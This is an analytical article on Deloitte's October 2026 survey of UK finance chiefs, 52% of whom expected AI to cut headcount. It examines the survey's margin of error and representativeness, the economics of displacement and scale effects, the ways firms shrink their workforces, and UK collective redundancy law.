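# The October 2026 Survey in Which British Finance Chiefs Expected AI to Cut Headcount

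## What the survey asked and what finance chiefs answered

On 14 October 2026 the accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte published the latest round of its quarterly survey of finance chiefs at large companies in the United Kingdom. Of the 66 respondents, 52% expected artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce their company's headcount over the next year. *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Singapore by The Straits Times, adds that two-thirds of the finance chiefs thought their company was only a quarter of the way through the changes they ultimately expect from AI. Only a third believed that AI would help to raise profit margins in the coming year.

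### Why ask a finance chief about staffing

A chief financial officer (CFO) is the executive responsible for a company's finances, including its budgets and forecasts. Wages are one of the largest costs at most big employers, so a forecast of next year's costs has to assume something about staffing, and the CFO answers for that forecast to the chief executive and the board. Managers also usually need the finance department's approval to fill a vacancy. CFOs are therefore likely to know early whether their company plans to employ fewer people. They are less well placed to judge what AI can do than, for example, the head of a call centre, who will often know better whether a tool can take over a given task. A CFO's forecast may simply include a saving that a supplier or colleague promised.

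CFOs are also increasingly involved in buying the technology. Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* reports that 48% of the 1,434 finance leaders in a separate Deloitte survey oversaw AI, technology spending and cost controls. Among those who had taken on responsibility for AI, two-thirds had done so within the past three years. Deloitte's introduction to its *Finance Trends 2027* report also describes finance leaders as more involved in decisions about AI and technology. The British survey covered a different and much smaller group of 66 CFOs, so these percentages can't be applied to them, though their involvement is probably growing too. That involvement makes CFOs better informed about AI projects. It may also make them more hopeful, since an executive who approved the spending has some reason to expect the savings that justified it.

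Headcount is the number of people a firm employs. It can fall through redundancy or attrition, and the Deloitte result covers both. Redundancy is dismissal because the employer needs fewer people for a kind of work. Attrition is the fall in staff numbers when people who resign or retire are not replaced. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees resign or retire during a year and it recruits only 60 replacements, its headcount falls by 4%, to 960, without any dismissals. A company can also make redundancies without changing its headcount, for example by dismissing 40 clerks and recruiting 40 engineers.

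The 52% is the share of CFOs who expected AI to reduce headcount, not the share who plan to dismiss people. Some of them may plan dismissals, while others may intend not to replace people who leave, in which case the loss falls mainly on jobseekers who would have filled those posts. Bloomberg's opening sentence, as printed in The Straits Times, described many large businesses as "ready to replace staff" with AI over the next year, which suggests dismissals more strongly than an expected fall in headcount does.

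### The survey and its respondents

Deloitte has run the CFO Survey every quarter since 2007. Deloitte (2026) describes its subject as sentiment and balance-sheet strategy among the UK's largest businesses. The titles of past editions concern Brexit, interest rates, credit conditions and, often, costs, as in "Cost is king" at the end of 2018, "CFOs double down on costs" at the end of 2024 and "Cost pressures mount" in the third quarter of 2025. Deloitte added questions on AI only recently.

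Deloitte collected answers for the October results between 17 September and 1 October 2026. The 66 respondents included 12 CFOs of FTSE 100 companies and 25 of FTSE 250 companies. The FTSE 100 contains the 100 largest companies by market value on the main London market, and the FTSE 250 contains the next 250. Market value, the total value of a company's shares, is a poor guide to how many people the company employs, since a mining group with a small British office can rank well above a supermarket chain with shops across the country.

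The remaining 29 CFOs came from outside both indices. In the previous round, this group included finance chiefs of large private companies, British subsidiaries of large groups listed abroad, and UK-listed companies in neither index (Deloitte, 2026). The mix of respondents has stayed fairly steady over the past year, and the October round was somewhat larger than the other two shown here.

| Round | Fieldwork | CFOs | FTSE 100 | FTSE 250 | Others |
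|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2–14 December 2025 | 55 | 9 | 18 | 28 |
| Q2 2026 | 1–13 July 2026 | 58 | 10 | 21 | 27 |
| Q3 2026 | 17 September–1 October 2026 | 66 | 12 | 25 | 29 |

Deloitte's *UK finance leaders upbeat on tech investment & potential for AI*, the release for the December 2025 round, reports that 31 of the 55 participating companies had shares listed in the UK. Together, those 31 were worth £389 billion, about 14% of the quoted UK equity market. The other 24 were private companies or British arms of foreign groups. A few dozen respondents can therefore represent a sizeable share of British business by value, though sampling error in so small a group is considerable.

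These CFOs had been trying to save money well before anyone asked them about AI and headcount. Deloitte (2026) reported that in the first quarter of 2026 their top priorities were cost control and building up cash, and that their hiring expectations had weakened. By July sentiment had improved a little. In *Growing AI optimism among CFOs*, Deloitte's UK chief economist, Debapratim De, saw a tilt towards new products, new markets and acquisitions, but cost reduction and cash control were still the top two priorities for the year ahead. Executives with those priorities have reasons to want a smaller payroll whatever AI can do, and may find AI a convenient way to get one.

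### What they said about AI

Thirty-four of the 66 CFOs (52%) expected AI to cut their company's headcount over the next year. This figure doesn't measure the size of the expected cuts, so a CFO who expected to lose five posts out of 20,000 counted the same as one who expected to lose a tenth of the workforce. Bloomberg's report did not break down the other 48%, which may include CFOs who expected no effect, expected AI to add jobs, or did not know.

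"Reduce headcount" is also ambiguous when a company is growing. If a CFO expects AI to remove 200 posts while a new warehouse adds 300, they could truthfully answer that AI will reduce headcount, even though the company would end the year with more people. Bloomberg wrote that CFOs "expect to cut headcount due to the technology", which most readers will take as a forecast that the total will fall. The finding is compatible with that reading, but it supports only the narrower claim that CFOs expect AI's own effect to be a reduction in headcount.

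Deloitte also asked CFOs how far their companies had got towards the change they ultimately expect from AI. The Straits Times gives only the largest group, the 67% (44 of 66) whose companies were a quarter of the way there. Bloomberg's report does not break down the other 22, some of whom may have been further along and some of whom may not have started. Even if all 22 were further along and expected AI to cut headcount, at least 12 of the 34 CFOs who expected cuts must have come from companies only a quarter of the way through.

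Most of these CFOs think the larger part of the change lies ahead of them. The question was about change in general, which could mean new software, reorganised departments or different products. Nothing suggests that job losses arrive in proportion to that change, so the eventual cuts can't be estimated by multiplying those in the first stage by four. Each CFO also measured progress against a personal expectation of what AI will finally do. An executive who became much more ambitious for AI over the summer could therefore report a smaller fraction achieved in September than in June, even if no project had gone backwards.

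The CFOs were more cautious about profits. Only a third, or 22 of the 66, believed that AI would help to increase their margins (profit as a share of revenue) in the next year, while 34 expected it to reduce headcount. Even if all 22 also expected a smaller workforce, at least 12 CFOs, nearly a fifth of the sample, thought AI would cut their staff numbers without helping their margins within the year. One obvious explanation for this odd result is that AI itself costs money.

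A margin can rise because costs fall or because revenue grows faster than costs, and Bloomberg's report does not make clear which the CFOs had in mind. It describes firms as using AI to cut costs but gives no percentages for operating costs or revenue. The larger survey of finance leaders offers a hint. Constellation Research reported that 36% in that survey saw productivity as the main return on AI and 23% named its help in generating revenue. Productivity is output per worker or per hour, and a company can raise it by producing more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer.

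### How their view of AI changed

Before October, the best-known AI result from the CFO Survey was the share of CFOs who had become more optimistic over the previous 12 months about AI's potential to improve their own company's performance. That share rose from 39% in the third quarter of 2024 to 59% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 73% in the second quarter of 2026. De called the last figure the highest since Deloitte began asking the question in 2024.

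These percentages measure how many CFOs became more optimistic about AI over a year, but people often report them as the share who are optimistic. The 73% excludes a CFO who was just as enthusiastic in the summer of 2025 as a year later, but includes one who had thought AI nearly useless and now thinks it slightly less so. In the opening bullet of its July release, Deloitte itself describes 73% of CFOs as "optimistic that AI will materially improve business performance", though it explains in the body that 73% reported an improvement in their optimism. In January, Bloomberg's *British CFOs More Optimistic That AI Will Boost Their Firms* (2026) similarly reported the earlier figure as 59% of CFOs who "expect" AI to improve their company's performance.

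When most respondents become more optimistic in one round, and a larger majority does so in the next, optimism has very likely risen, but the series doesn't show how high it is now. The comparison periods also overlap. CFOs answering in December 2025 looked back to December 2024, and those answering in July 2026 looked back to July 2025, so a single burst of enthusiasm in the autumn of 2025 would raise both readings.

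Other answers from July are easier to interpret because they concern what CFOs expected to happen. Half expected productivity gains over the following 12 months, and 78% expected greater productivity and better business performance over five years. Almost all (93%) expected UK businesses to invest more in digital technology within the year. The only July question about AI and jobs concerned graduate recruitment. The share of CFOs who expected AI to reduce their graduate recruitment over the next year was 47 percentage points larger than the share who expected AI to increase it, a difference Deloitte calls a net balance. CFOs expected cost control in general to be a bigger drag on graduate recruitment than AI.

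The graduate question is the closest thing in that release to a precedent for the October result. The two figures do not make a trend, because the graduate figure is a difference between two percentages and covers only one group of recruits, while the October figure is a plain percentage and covers the entire workforce. The rise in optimism is also compatible with the expected fall in headcount. Deloitte asked CFOs how optimistic they were about their own company's performance, and a CFO who believes that AI will let the company do the same work with fewer people could well count that as an improvement.

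## How far 66 answers can speak for British firms

The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's story under the headline "AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms, CFOs say". The shorter title shown in browser tabs and social media links, "AI to cut headcount at more than half of firms", omits both the CFOs and the country. Both versions rest on the answers of about 34 people. Those people were finance chiefs at large companies giving their expectations, but the headlines describe what AI will do at firms in general.

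### The margin of error

Thirty-four out of 66 is 51.5%, which rounds to 52%. If one of those 34 CFOs had answered differently, the share would have been exactly half, and "more than half" would have been false.

The standard error is the usual measure of this fragility. It is roughly how far the share in a random sample tends to fall from the true share in the population. The formula is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share in the sample and n is the number of people in it. Here that gives √(0.515 × 0.485 / 66), or about 6.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result. If a researcher drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For the Deloitte figure, the interval runs from 39.5% to 63.6%.

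Even if Deloitte had picked its 66 CFOs at random from a complete list of large companies, its result would be consistent with anywhere from two-fifths to more than three-fifths of all CFOs at those companies expecting AI to cut headcount. For a result of 52%, the whole confidence interval would lie above one half only with a random sample of about 2,400.

Government statisticians routinely make this kind of allowance. The number of UK businesses fell by an estimated 104,000 in the year to the start of 2026. *UK business population falls by 104,000 as self-employed numbers drop* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the official release describes this fall as not statistically confirmed. The 95% interval around the total was plus or minus 109,000, which is larger than the fall itself. By that standard, 34 answers out of 66 can show at most that about half of large-company CFOs expect AI to reduce headcount.

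### Who answers, and who doesn't

The real uncertainty is wider than 40% to 64%, because the formula assumes a random sample and Deloitte's panel consists of volunteers. A confidence interval accounts for chance in who gets sampled, but not for the possibility that CFOs who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them. Nobody can calculate from the answers how much wider the range should be.

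Suppose, for illustration, that Deloitte invited 200 CFOs and 66 replied, 34 of whom expected AI to cut headcount. If 40% of the 134 who didn't reply expected the same, the share among all 200 would be 44%. If 60% did, it would be 57%. Deloitte's notes to its July round give the number of CFOs who took part, but not how many it invited or how it chose them, so readers can't work out a response rate.

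The direction of any bias is hard to guess. The questionnaire covers risk, financing and valuations as well as technology, so CFOs probably do not fill it in out of enthusiasm for AI. Companies that already work with Deloitte may be more likely to reply, and if they also have more AI projects under way, the 52% will be too high. But a CFO in the middle of a large redundancy programme may have no time for questionnaires, which would make the figure too low.

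Deloitte's *CFO Signals*, a similar survey in North America, states in its notes that it is not meant to be scientific in the number of respondents, their selection or the response rate, and that its results don't necessarily indicate trends across the economy. A panel of 66 volunteers in Britain has the same limits.

The government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), which aims to describe all businesses, weighted responses by firm size and sector. If small builders make up a tenth of businesses but only a twentieth of replies, for example, each small builder's answer counts double. Weighting couldn't make the Deloitte panel representative of British firms, because the panel contains no small builders.

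### A share or a net balance?

It is also unclear whether the 52% is a simple share of CFOs or a net balance, meaning the share expecting a rise minus the share expecting a fall. Deloitte presents many of its results as net balances, which it describes as standard practice in central bank surveys. If one CFO in ten expects headcount to rise, six expect it to fall and three expect no change, the net balance is 10% minus 60%, or minus 50%. This can also be reported as a net 50% expecting a fall. The net balance would be the same if five expected a fall and five expected no change, even though fewer CFOs would expect a fall.

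Deloitte reversed the sign in this way for its July question on graduate recruitment, since most of the factors it asked about reduced hiring. Its example was outsourcing, which 37% of CFOs expected to reduce their graduate hiring and 4% expected to increase it, for a net 33%. The example is useful because the written definition just before it mistakenly subtracts the percentage expecting an increase from itself, which would always give zero.

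Deloitte said in its release for the December 2025 round that it marks such figures with the word "net". Bloomberg gave the 52% without that word, so it is most naturally read as a plain share of respondents. But news reports sometimes omit the word. In October 2025 investingLive (2025), relaying a Reuters story, wrote that a record 84% of CFOs expected higher operating costs, while Family Business United's *UK Finance Leaders Report Rising Cost Pressures In Latest Survey* gave the same result as "a net 84%". If the figure was net, the share of CFOs who expected costs to rise could have been anything from 84% to 92%.

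Bloomberg's wording therefore suggests that 52% is a plain share, but this isn't certain, because Deloitte had used a net balance for AI and graduate jobs only three months earlier. On either reading, more than half of the respondents expected AI to reduce headcount. If 52% is a plain share, 34 CFOs expected a reduction. If it is a net balance, 34 more CFOs expected a reduction than expected an increase, so the number expecting a reduction was between 34, if nobody expected an increase, and 50, if the other 16 all did. The plain share is also the more cautious reading, because it gives the low end of that range.

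### British firms and British workers

Generalising from "52% of surveyed CFOs" to "more than half of British firms" is much harder to defend. According to Ingham, Britain had 5.6 million private businesses at the start of 2026, of which 8,355 had 250 or more staff. The Department for Business and Trade's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025) gives a fuller breakdown for a year earlier, when the number of large businesses was almost the same.

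| Employees | Businesses | Share of businesses | People working in them | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,272,535 | 75% | 4.7 million | 17% |
| 1–9 | 1,150,875 | 20% | 4.2 million | 15% |
| 10–49 | 220,085 | 4% | 4.3 million | 15% |
| 50–249 | 38,435 | 0.7% | 3.7 million | 13% |
| 250 or more | 8,335 | 0.15% | 11.2 million | 40% |

Three-quarters of British businesses have no employees apart from their owners. The headline therefore can't be literally true, because most firms have no headcount for AI to cut. Of the 1.4 million businesses that do employ people, about four in five have fewer than ten staff, and firms that small rarely have a finance chief. Their owners may use the same AI tools as a bank, but they have no department of 200 clerks to shrink, and losing one person out of nine is a much bigger step than leaving a few vacancies open in a workforce of thousands.

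The survey looks far more relevant when one counts workers instead of firms. Large businesses are 0.15% of the total but account for 40% of private-sector employment, or 48% if businesses with no employees are left out. They employ an average of about 1,350 people each. If the 66 CFOs were typical of large companies, their answers would be some evidence about businesses where 11.2 million people work. They would also be a better guide to what may happen to jobs than answers from 66 randomly chosen British businesses, since about 50 of those would employ nobody.

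The 66 companies may not be typical of British firms. They amount to less than 1% of businesses with 250 or more staff. The survey covers the stock market better, with 37 CFOs from the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250, or just over a tenth of the companies in those indices. Deloitte describes its respondents by index, but a breakdown by industry would be more useful here. According to the Department for Business and Trade, retail and wholesale firms account for 22% of employment in large businesses, and administrative and support services for another 14%. A panel with few of either would miss a substantial part of the large-company workforce. The department's figures also exclude government and not-for-profit organisations, and the Deloitte result is not evidence about hospitals, schools or councils.

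The survey counts each CFO's answer once, whether the company employs 500 people or 50,000, so even within the panel, the percentage of companies expecting cuts can differ greatly from the percentage of workers they employ. If two companies with 1,000 staff each expected cuts and a third with 50,000 did not, 67% of the companies would expect cuts, but those two would employ only 4% of the workers.

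### What an answer of "reduce" leaves out

The 52% covers reductions of any size and form, so it doesn't distinguish small cuts from large ones. Some surveys include that detail. In one by the research firm Gartner, 42% of CFOs predicted that AI would reduce headcount in support functions such as human resources and IT, and a third expected reductions of between 1% and 5% (CFO Brew, 2025).

Some of the job cuts that finance chiefs expect may be outside Britain. Many of the largest companies on the London market employ most of their staff abroad. A CFO who expects AI to shrink a customer service centre in Manila or an accounts office in Kraków could correctly answer that it will reduce the company's headcount, even if no British jobs are at risk. The finance chief of a foreign group's British subsidiary, by contrast, may be thinking only of the UK workforce while head office plans cuts elsewhere.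 The 52% may well include both kinds of answer, and Bloomberg's report doesn't separate British jobs from overseas ones.

CFOs with very different levels of confidence can also give the same answer. One who has already taken 300 posts out of next year's budget would choose the same answer as one who thinks a small reduction is slightly more likely than not. A majority of CFOs can therefore expect a reduction without a majority of companies seeing one, even if every CFO judges the odds correctly. Suppose the 34 who expected a reduction each thought it 60% likely, and the other 32 each thought it 20% likely. If they were all right about the odds, AI would reduce headcount at about 27 of the 66 companies, or 41%.

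### Deloitte's interest and its record

Deloitte has a commercial interest in the subject. Its American firm lists "AI & Engineering" among its services, and its web page *Finance Workforce Strategy in the AI Era* advises CFOs on preparing their teams. A survey in which finance chiefs expect large changes from AI is good advertising for such services. A CFO who reads that half of their peers expect a smaller workforce may feel some pressure to plan for one too.

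That is a reason to look closely at which questions Deloitte asks and which answers it promotes, but a much weaker reason to suspect its counting. The July round was the 76th, and most of those rounds had nothing to do with AI. Deloitte publishes the survey's historical data, which financial data services including Bloomberg and LSEG also carry, so distorting the figures would risk a reputation built over almost two decades. Some of the results, such as the CFOs' doubts about margins, also do little to help Deloitte sell its services.

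The best argument for taking the 52% seriously is that it comes from CFOs, who, unlike economists or members of the public, can help make a forecast of lower headcount come true. If the finance department assumes that AI will save 2% of next year's wage bill and budgets accordingly, managers have to find that 2% somewhere, perhaps by leaving vacancies open, whether or not the software works as its supplier promised. A later drop in headcount at these companies therefore wouldn't prove that the CFOs had judged the technology correctly.

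Repeating a survey question can reveal trends that a single poll of 66 people can't. In April 2026, commenting for Deloitte on its first-quarter survey results, the economist Ian Stewart compared CFOs' focus on cost control with 16 years of earlier answers and concluded that it had rarely been stronger. The question about AI and headcount has no comparable history. If Deloitte keeps asking it, a steady rise or fall over several rounds would be informative even though the panel is unrepresentative, provided that the mix of companies stays much the same. With 66 different CFOs in each of two rounds, the share expecting cuts would have to change by about 17 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A smaller change would be enough if many of the same people answered both times.

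## How AI lets a firm employ fewer people

AI tools take over or speed up tasks, and most jobs combine several tasks. A company can therefore save a lot of working time and still need all its employees. Whether headcount falls depends on what managers do with the saved time.

### From a faster task to a smaller payroll

Suppose a company's accounts department has 20 clerks, who match invoices to orders, chase missing paperwork and answer suppliers' questions. The company buys a tool that does the matching, which used to take 30% of the clerks' time. Checking the tool's work takes a third of the time saved, so the net saving is 20% of the department's time, equivalent to four full-time posts.

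The company still employs 20 clerks, each with about one spare day a week. To reduce the wage bill, a manager has to reorganise the department so that 16 people can do all the work, perhaps by having a few of them handle all the suppliers' questions. Otherwise, the clerks may spend the spare time clearing a backlog, checking invoices more carefully or doing nothing in particular. The Next Web's *UK finance chiefs are warming to AI* refers to research showing that people often waste the time AI frees up.

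The manager could instead keep all 20 clerks and get more done. IT Pro's *UK firms are automating roles* describes an AI receptionist that picks up routine enquiries when staff are unavailable. If those calls used to go unanswered, the company now serves more customers without reducing its receptionists' work. If the tool also answers calls during office hours, the receptionists have spare time, and their manager faces the same choice as the manager in accounts.

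That choice depends largely on whether there is more work worth doing. A company that processes invoices faster doesn't receive more of them, so its accounts department has little use for four spare posts. But a software team with two years of customer requests to work through can use every hour it saves. AI is therefore more likely to shrink support functions such as accounts than teams that produce something the company could sell more of.

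The accountancy firm EY surveyed 1,200 chief executives in 21 countries in August and September 2026. Four in five thought that over the next three years AI would affect roles, skills and the organisation of work more than the size of the workforce, according to Human Resources Director's *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs believe* (2026). This is compatible with the Deloitte result. If a chief executive expected AI to redesign half the company's jobs and remove 3% of them, they would agree with EY's statement, and the company's CFO could truthfully tell Deloitte that AI will reduce headcount.

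### Displacement, scale and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a framework for working out whether automation raises or lowers the demand for workers. In that framework, the displacement effect is the fall in demand for workers when software takes over tasks they did. In the accounts department, that fall is four posts.

The scale effect works in the other direction. Automation lowers a firm's costs, so the firm can charge less and sell more, and it needs people to produce the extra output. Macroeconomists usually call this the productivity effect. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the balance between the two effects depends on how closely AI can substitute for people. If AI is a perfect substitute for workers, displacement dominates and wages fall. If AI and workers complement each other enough, wages rise, although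 a larger share of income still goes to the owners of capital. The model deals with wages across an economy, but a single company has to pay roughly the going wage, so it adjusts mainly by changing how many people it employs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo add a reinstatement effect, in which technology raises demand for workers by creating new tasks that people do better than machines. Some firms are already hiring for such tasks. IT Pro reports a survey by the software company Box in which nearly half of firms were hiring "AI agent operators" and 32% were adding specialists in workflow automation. Box sells AI products, so its customers may not be typical. New tasks may also appear at a different firm from the one that lost the old ones. If a retailer cuts 50 customer service jobs while its software supplier hires ten engineers, the retailer's CFO would count only the cuts when answering the survey.

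Scale and new tasks may not make up for displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. Their data predate today's AI and are of little use for estimating the size of its effect, but they show that the offsetting forces can be weak for a long time.

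### A worked example

A firm's output equals its headcount multiplied by its output per worker. For small changes, this means that:

headcount growth ≈ output growth − growth in output per worker

A firm's headcount is, by definition, its output divided by its output per worker. If output per worker rises by 5% and the firm produces no more than before, it needs about 5% fewer people. If output also rises by 5%, headcount stays the same. This is true whatever causes the changes. To forecast headcount, one has to estimate how much more the firm will sell.

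The following example is an illustration and does not describe any real company. It assumes that:

- AI raises output per worker by 5%.
- Labour makes up 60% of the firm's costs, and wages don't change.
- The AI tools cost nothing.
- The firm passes the whole saving on to customers in lower prices.
- The price elasticity of demand is 0.8, so a 1% price cut raises sales by 0.8%.

The firm needs about 5% less labour for each unit it produces. As labour is 60% of costs, the cost of a unit falls by 3%, and so does the price. Sales rise by 0.8 × 3%, or 2.4%. Headcount therefore changes by 2.4% − 5%, or −2.6%. This equals 5% × (0.8 × 0.6 − 1), where −1 is the displacement effect and 0.8 × 0.6 is the scale effect, which here offsets nearly half of the displacement.

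For a firm with 10,000 employees, 2.6% is 260 posts. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, which are changed one at a time in the table.

| Assumption changed | Output | Headcount | Posts, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4% | −2.6% | −260 |
| Firm passes on half of the saving | +1.2% | −3.8% | −380 |
| Firm passes on none of the saving | 0% | −5.0% | −500 |
| AI tools add 1% to costs | +1.6% | −3.4% | −340 |
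| Price elasticity is 2 | +6.0% | +1.0% | +100 |
| Sales grow by a further 3% for other reasons | +5.4% | +0.4% | +40 |

AI increases headcount only if the price elasticity of demand multiplied by labour's share of costs is more than 1. If labour is 60% of costs, the elasticity has to exceed about 1.67. If labour is only 20% of costs, it has to exceed 5, because the same percentage saving on labour lowers the price by much less.

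How much a price cut raises a firm's sales depends heavily on what its competitors do. If only one firm cuts its prices, it can take customers from its rivals, so its sales may rise sharply. If every firm buys the same tools and cuts its prices by the same amount, none takes customers from the others, and sales grow only as far as customers buy more of the product in total. An early adopter might therefore take sales from slower rivals and add staff, then cut those jobs once the rivals catch up.

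More expensive AI tools lead to more job losses in this example, provided that the firm still buys them and output per worker still rises by 5%. The tools displace just as many workers, but the price of the firm's product falls by less, so the scale effect is weaker. Job losses are greatest when the tools save the firm barely more than they cost.

In the table's last row, the firm ends the year with 40 more employees, even though AI on its own removed 260 posts. The Straits Times describes such growth, writing that AI and high employment costs are encouraging firms to expand with fewer roles. Human Resources Director quotes Shane Dunn, an EY partner in Canada, as saying that chief executives there mainly measure AI's effect on productivity by higher output without extra staff or capital.

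A reduction of 260 is small compared with the number of people who normally leave a large employer. If 10% of the 10,000 employees resigned or retired during the year, the firm could reach its new size by filling 740 of the 1,000 vacancies. If only 5% left, it could still fill almost half of the 500 vacancies. Attrition alone would be too slow only if fewer than 2.6% of staff left in a year.

Cutting posts without dismissals takes longer when AI affects one department much more than the rest. If all 260 posts were in a customer service centre with 600 staff, and 10% of those staff left each year, the centre would take more than five years to shrink by that much. The firm could move some people into vacancies elsewhere, but a customer service agent in Sunderland can't easily fill an engineering vacancy in Bristol.

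### Ways to shrink a workforce

A hiring freeze is the quickest way to start. Managers stop recruiting from outside, and headcount falls as people leave. Managers don't have to judge which posts AI has made unnecessary, but the main drawback is that a freeze leaves gaps wherever people happen to resign, including in teams that AI hasn't helped at all. Companies that can wait may prefer to review each vacancy as it comes up. In the accounts department, the manager would leave the first four vacancies unfilled and then recruit normally.

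A firm can also avoid dismissals by hiring fewer graduates, apprentices and school leavers. Large employers usually set these numbers once a year, so a company can recruit 200 graduates instead of 300 with a single decision, before it makes any offers. Junior staff also tend to do the routine drafting, checking and research that AI handles relatively well. That may be one reason CFOs expected AI to reduce graduate recruitment, as Deloitte found in July. In a survey of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries by the standards body BSI, 49% thought AI had already reduced entry-level opportunities (Martins, 2026, *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent*).

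Employers could respond to the same tools by hiring more juniors. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites field evidence that generative AI raises the productivity of less experienced workers most. If a trainee with an AI tool can do work that used to require three years' experience, trainees become better value for money. A company that stops hiring them will also run short of experienced staff later.

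Professional services firms, which recruit large groups of trainees every year, may already be reconsidering cuts to recruitment. *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the chief executive of PwC UK, one of the country's largest accountancy firms, expected the hiring of young people across the sector to "push back up" despite fears about AI. The forecast comes from someone with an interest in attracting applicants, and it doesn't prove that hiring has recovered. But it illustrates how easily a firm can reverse a cut in recruitment by taking on more trainees the next year. Dismissals of experienced staff are harder to reverse, because those people may now work for a competitor.

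Companies can also reduce their use of contractors and agency workers, often at short notice and with no redundancy pay. Many firms leave these workers out of their headcount. At those firms, ending 200 contracts saves money without changing the figure that Deloitte asked about. By contrast, a company that hands its payroll department to an outside supplier reports a lower headcount, even if the supplier employs just as many people to do the work.

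Redundancy is the fastest way to make a large cut in a particular department, and the most expensive. Employers often begin by asking for volunteers, who usually leave with more than the legal minimum payment. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover plans to cut around 4,000 jobs over two years, most of them in the UK. It hopes to do this mainly through voluntary redundancy among salaried and management staff, according to *Collective redundancy consultation* (McDonald, 2026). The company presented the plan as part of a £1.7 billion cost-saving programme, so the case is not evidence that AI is replacing its managers, but it does show that even an employer cutting thousands of jobs may try to avoid compulsory dismissals. A drawback of voluntary redundancy is that the people most willing to leave are often those who can most easily find another job.

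### What redundancy law requires

An employer in England, Scotland or Wales must consult collectively if it proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days. An establishment is usually a single workplace, such as a factory or a shop. The employer must inform representatives of the affected staff and discuss the plan with them before making a final decision. Consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal for 20 to 99 proposed redundancies, and at least 45 days before it for 100 or more, according to Bevan Brittan's *Doubling the redundancy protective award* (2026).

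Consultation has to cover whether the employer can avoid the dismissals, reduce their number or soften their consequences. McDonald stresses that it is more than a procedure for choosing who goes. An employer that blames AI should expect questions about whether the tool works and whether attrition or retraining could save as much. The employer doesn't have to accept the representatives' proposals, but it has to consider them while the plan can still change.

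If an employer fails to consult, its employees can go to an employment tribunal, which may order it to pay them compensation called a protective award. The maximum doubled from 90 to 180 days' pay per person for dismissals on or after 6 April 2026. The increase is meant to deter employers from deliberately avoiding consultation, according to the government's *Factsheet* on the change. A day's pay is not capped, so the total can reach about half of the affected employees' annual wage bill, as the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Collective redundancy consultation* points out. If the firm in the worked example dismissed 260 people on £40,000 a year without consulting anyone, it could owe them about £5.1 million.

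The rule leaves a gap for companies with many sites. A chain that makes five people redundant at each of 300 shops dismisses 1,500 people, but if each shop counts as a separate establishment, none reaches the threshold of 20. The government's *Options assessment threshold for triggering collective redundancy obligations* describes this as a failure to protect employees adequately during large-scale redundancies. AI could make the gap matter more, because the same scheduling or stock-control software can remove a few hours of work at every branch.

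The Employment Rights Act 2025 will close part of the gap by adding a threshold for redundancies across the whole organisation. In its consultation *Make Work Pay* (2026), the government considered either a single threshold between 250 and 1,000 or thresholds that vary with employer size. According to CIPD's *Employment Rights Act 2025 collective consultation redundancy*, guidance from the professional body for human resources staff, the new test will apply from April 2027 and regulations will set the exact level. If the 260 redundancies in the worked example were spread thinly across the country, they would require collective consultation under a threshold of 250 but not under one of 300.

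From 1 January 2027, employees will also be able to claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years, and the cap on compensation will disappear, according to The Global Recruiter's *Employment Rights Act Timeline* (2026). Employers will still be able to make people redundant, but they will need a fair reason and a fair procedure for recent recruits as well as long-serving staff. Both this change and the new threshold fall within the year the CFOs were forecasting in September 2026. A company already planning scattered redundancies has some reason to complete them before April.

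Attrition avoids most of these requirements. An employer that doesn't replace a retiring clerk dismisses nobody, so it has nobody to consult, pays no redundancy money and runs no risk of an unfair dismissal claim. Voluntary redundancy is different, since volunteers normally count towards the threshold of 20. The law only partly explains why employers prefer attrition. A delay of 45 days is short compared with the time a large company takes to install new software, and an employer can avoid a protective award by consulting properly. Severance payments, the risk of a strike, bad publicity and the effect on the remaining staff probably matter at least as much as the law.

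### Why a smaller workforce need not raise margins

Only a third of the CFOs expected AI to help raise margins, although more than half expected it to reduce headcount. One reason may be that firms pass their savings on to customers. Suppose the firm in the worked example sells a product for £100 and spends £90 on each one, a margin of 10%. AI lowers the cost by 3% to £87.30, and the firm lowers its price by 3% to £97. It now employs 2.6% fewer people and earns £9.70 on each sale, which is still a 10% margin.

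Companies usually pass on savings because of competition. If competitors have the same tools and start cutting prices, a firm that doesn't cut its own will lose sales. The first firm to use a tool well may earn higher margins for a while, but the advantage is unlikely to last if any company can subscribe to the same tool.

Timing is another reason a CFO might correctly expect AI to reduce headcount within 12 months without raising margins. Suppose the firm with 10,000 employees keeps its prices unchanged and leaves 260 posts empty, each of which cost £50,000 a year, for a full saving of £13 million a year. If people leave at an even rate over the first year, the average post is empty for only half of it, so the firm saves £6.5 million. It spends £4 million on AI subscriptions and £3 million on installation and training, which leaves it £500,000 worse off that year. In the second year it saves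 £13 million and pays only for the subscriptions, so it gains £9 million. Redundancies could remove the posts sooner, but severance payments would add to the first year's costs.

Earlier answers from British CFOs fit this pattern. In a previous edition of the survey, 77% expected technology investment to raise productivity and growth over five years, but few expected much gain within 12 months (The Next Web).

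Spending on AI can also be hard to predict, since suppliers often charge by usage. Most companies in Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) would need several working days or longer to pause their use of AI if its cost exceeded the approved limit. A finance chief who can't stop the spending quickly has good reason not to promise higher margins.

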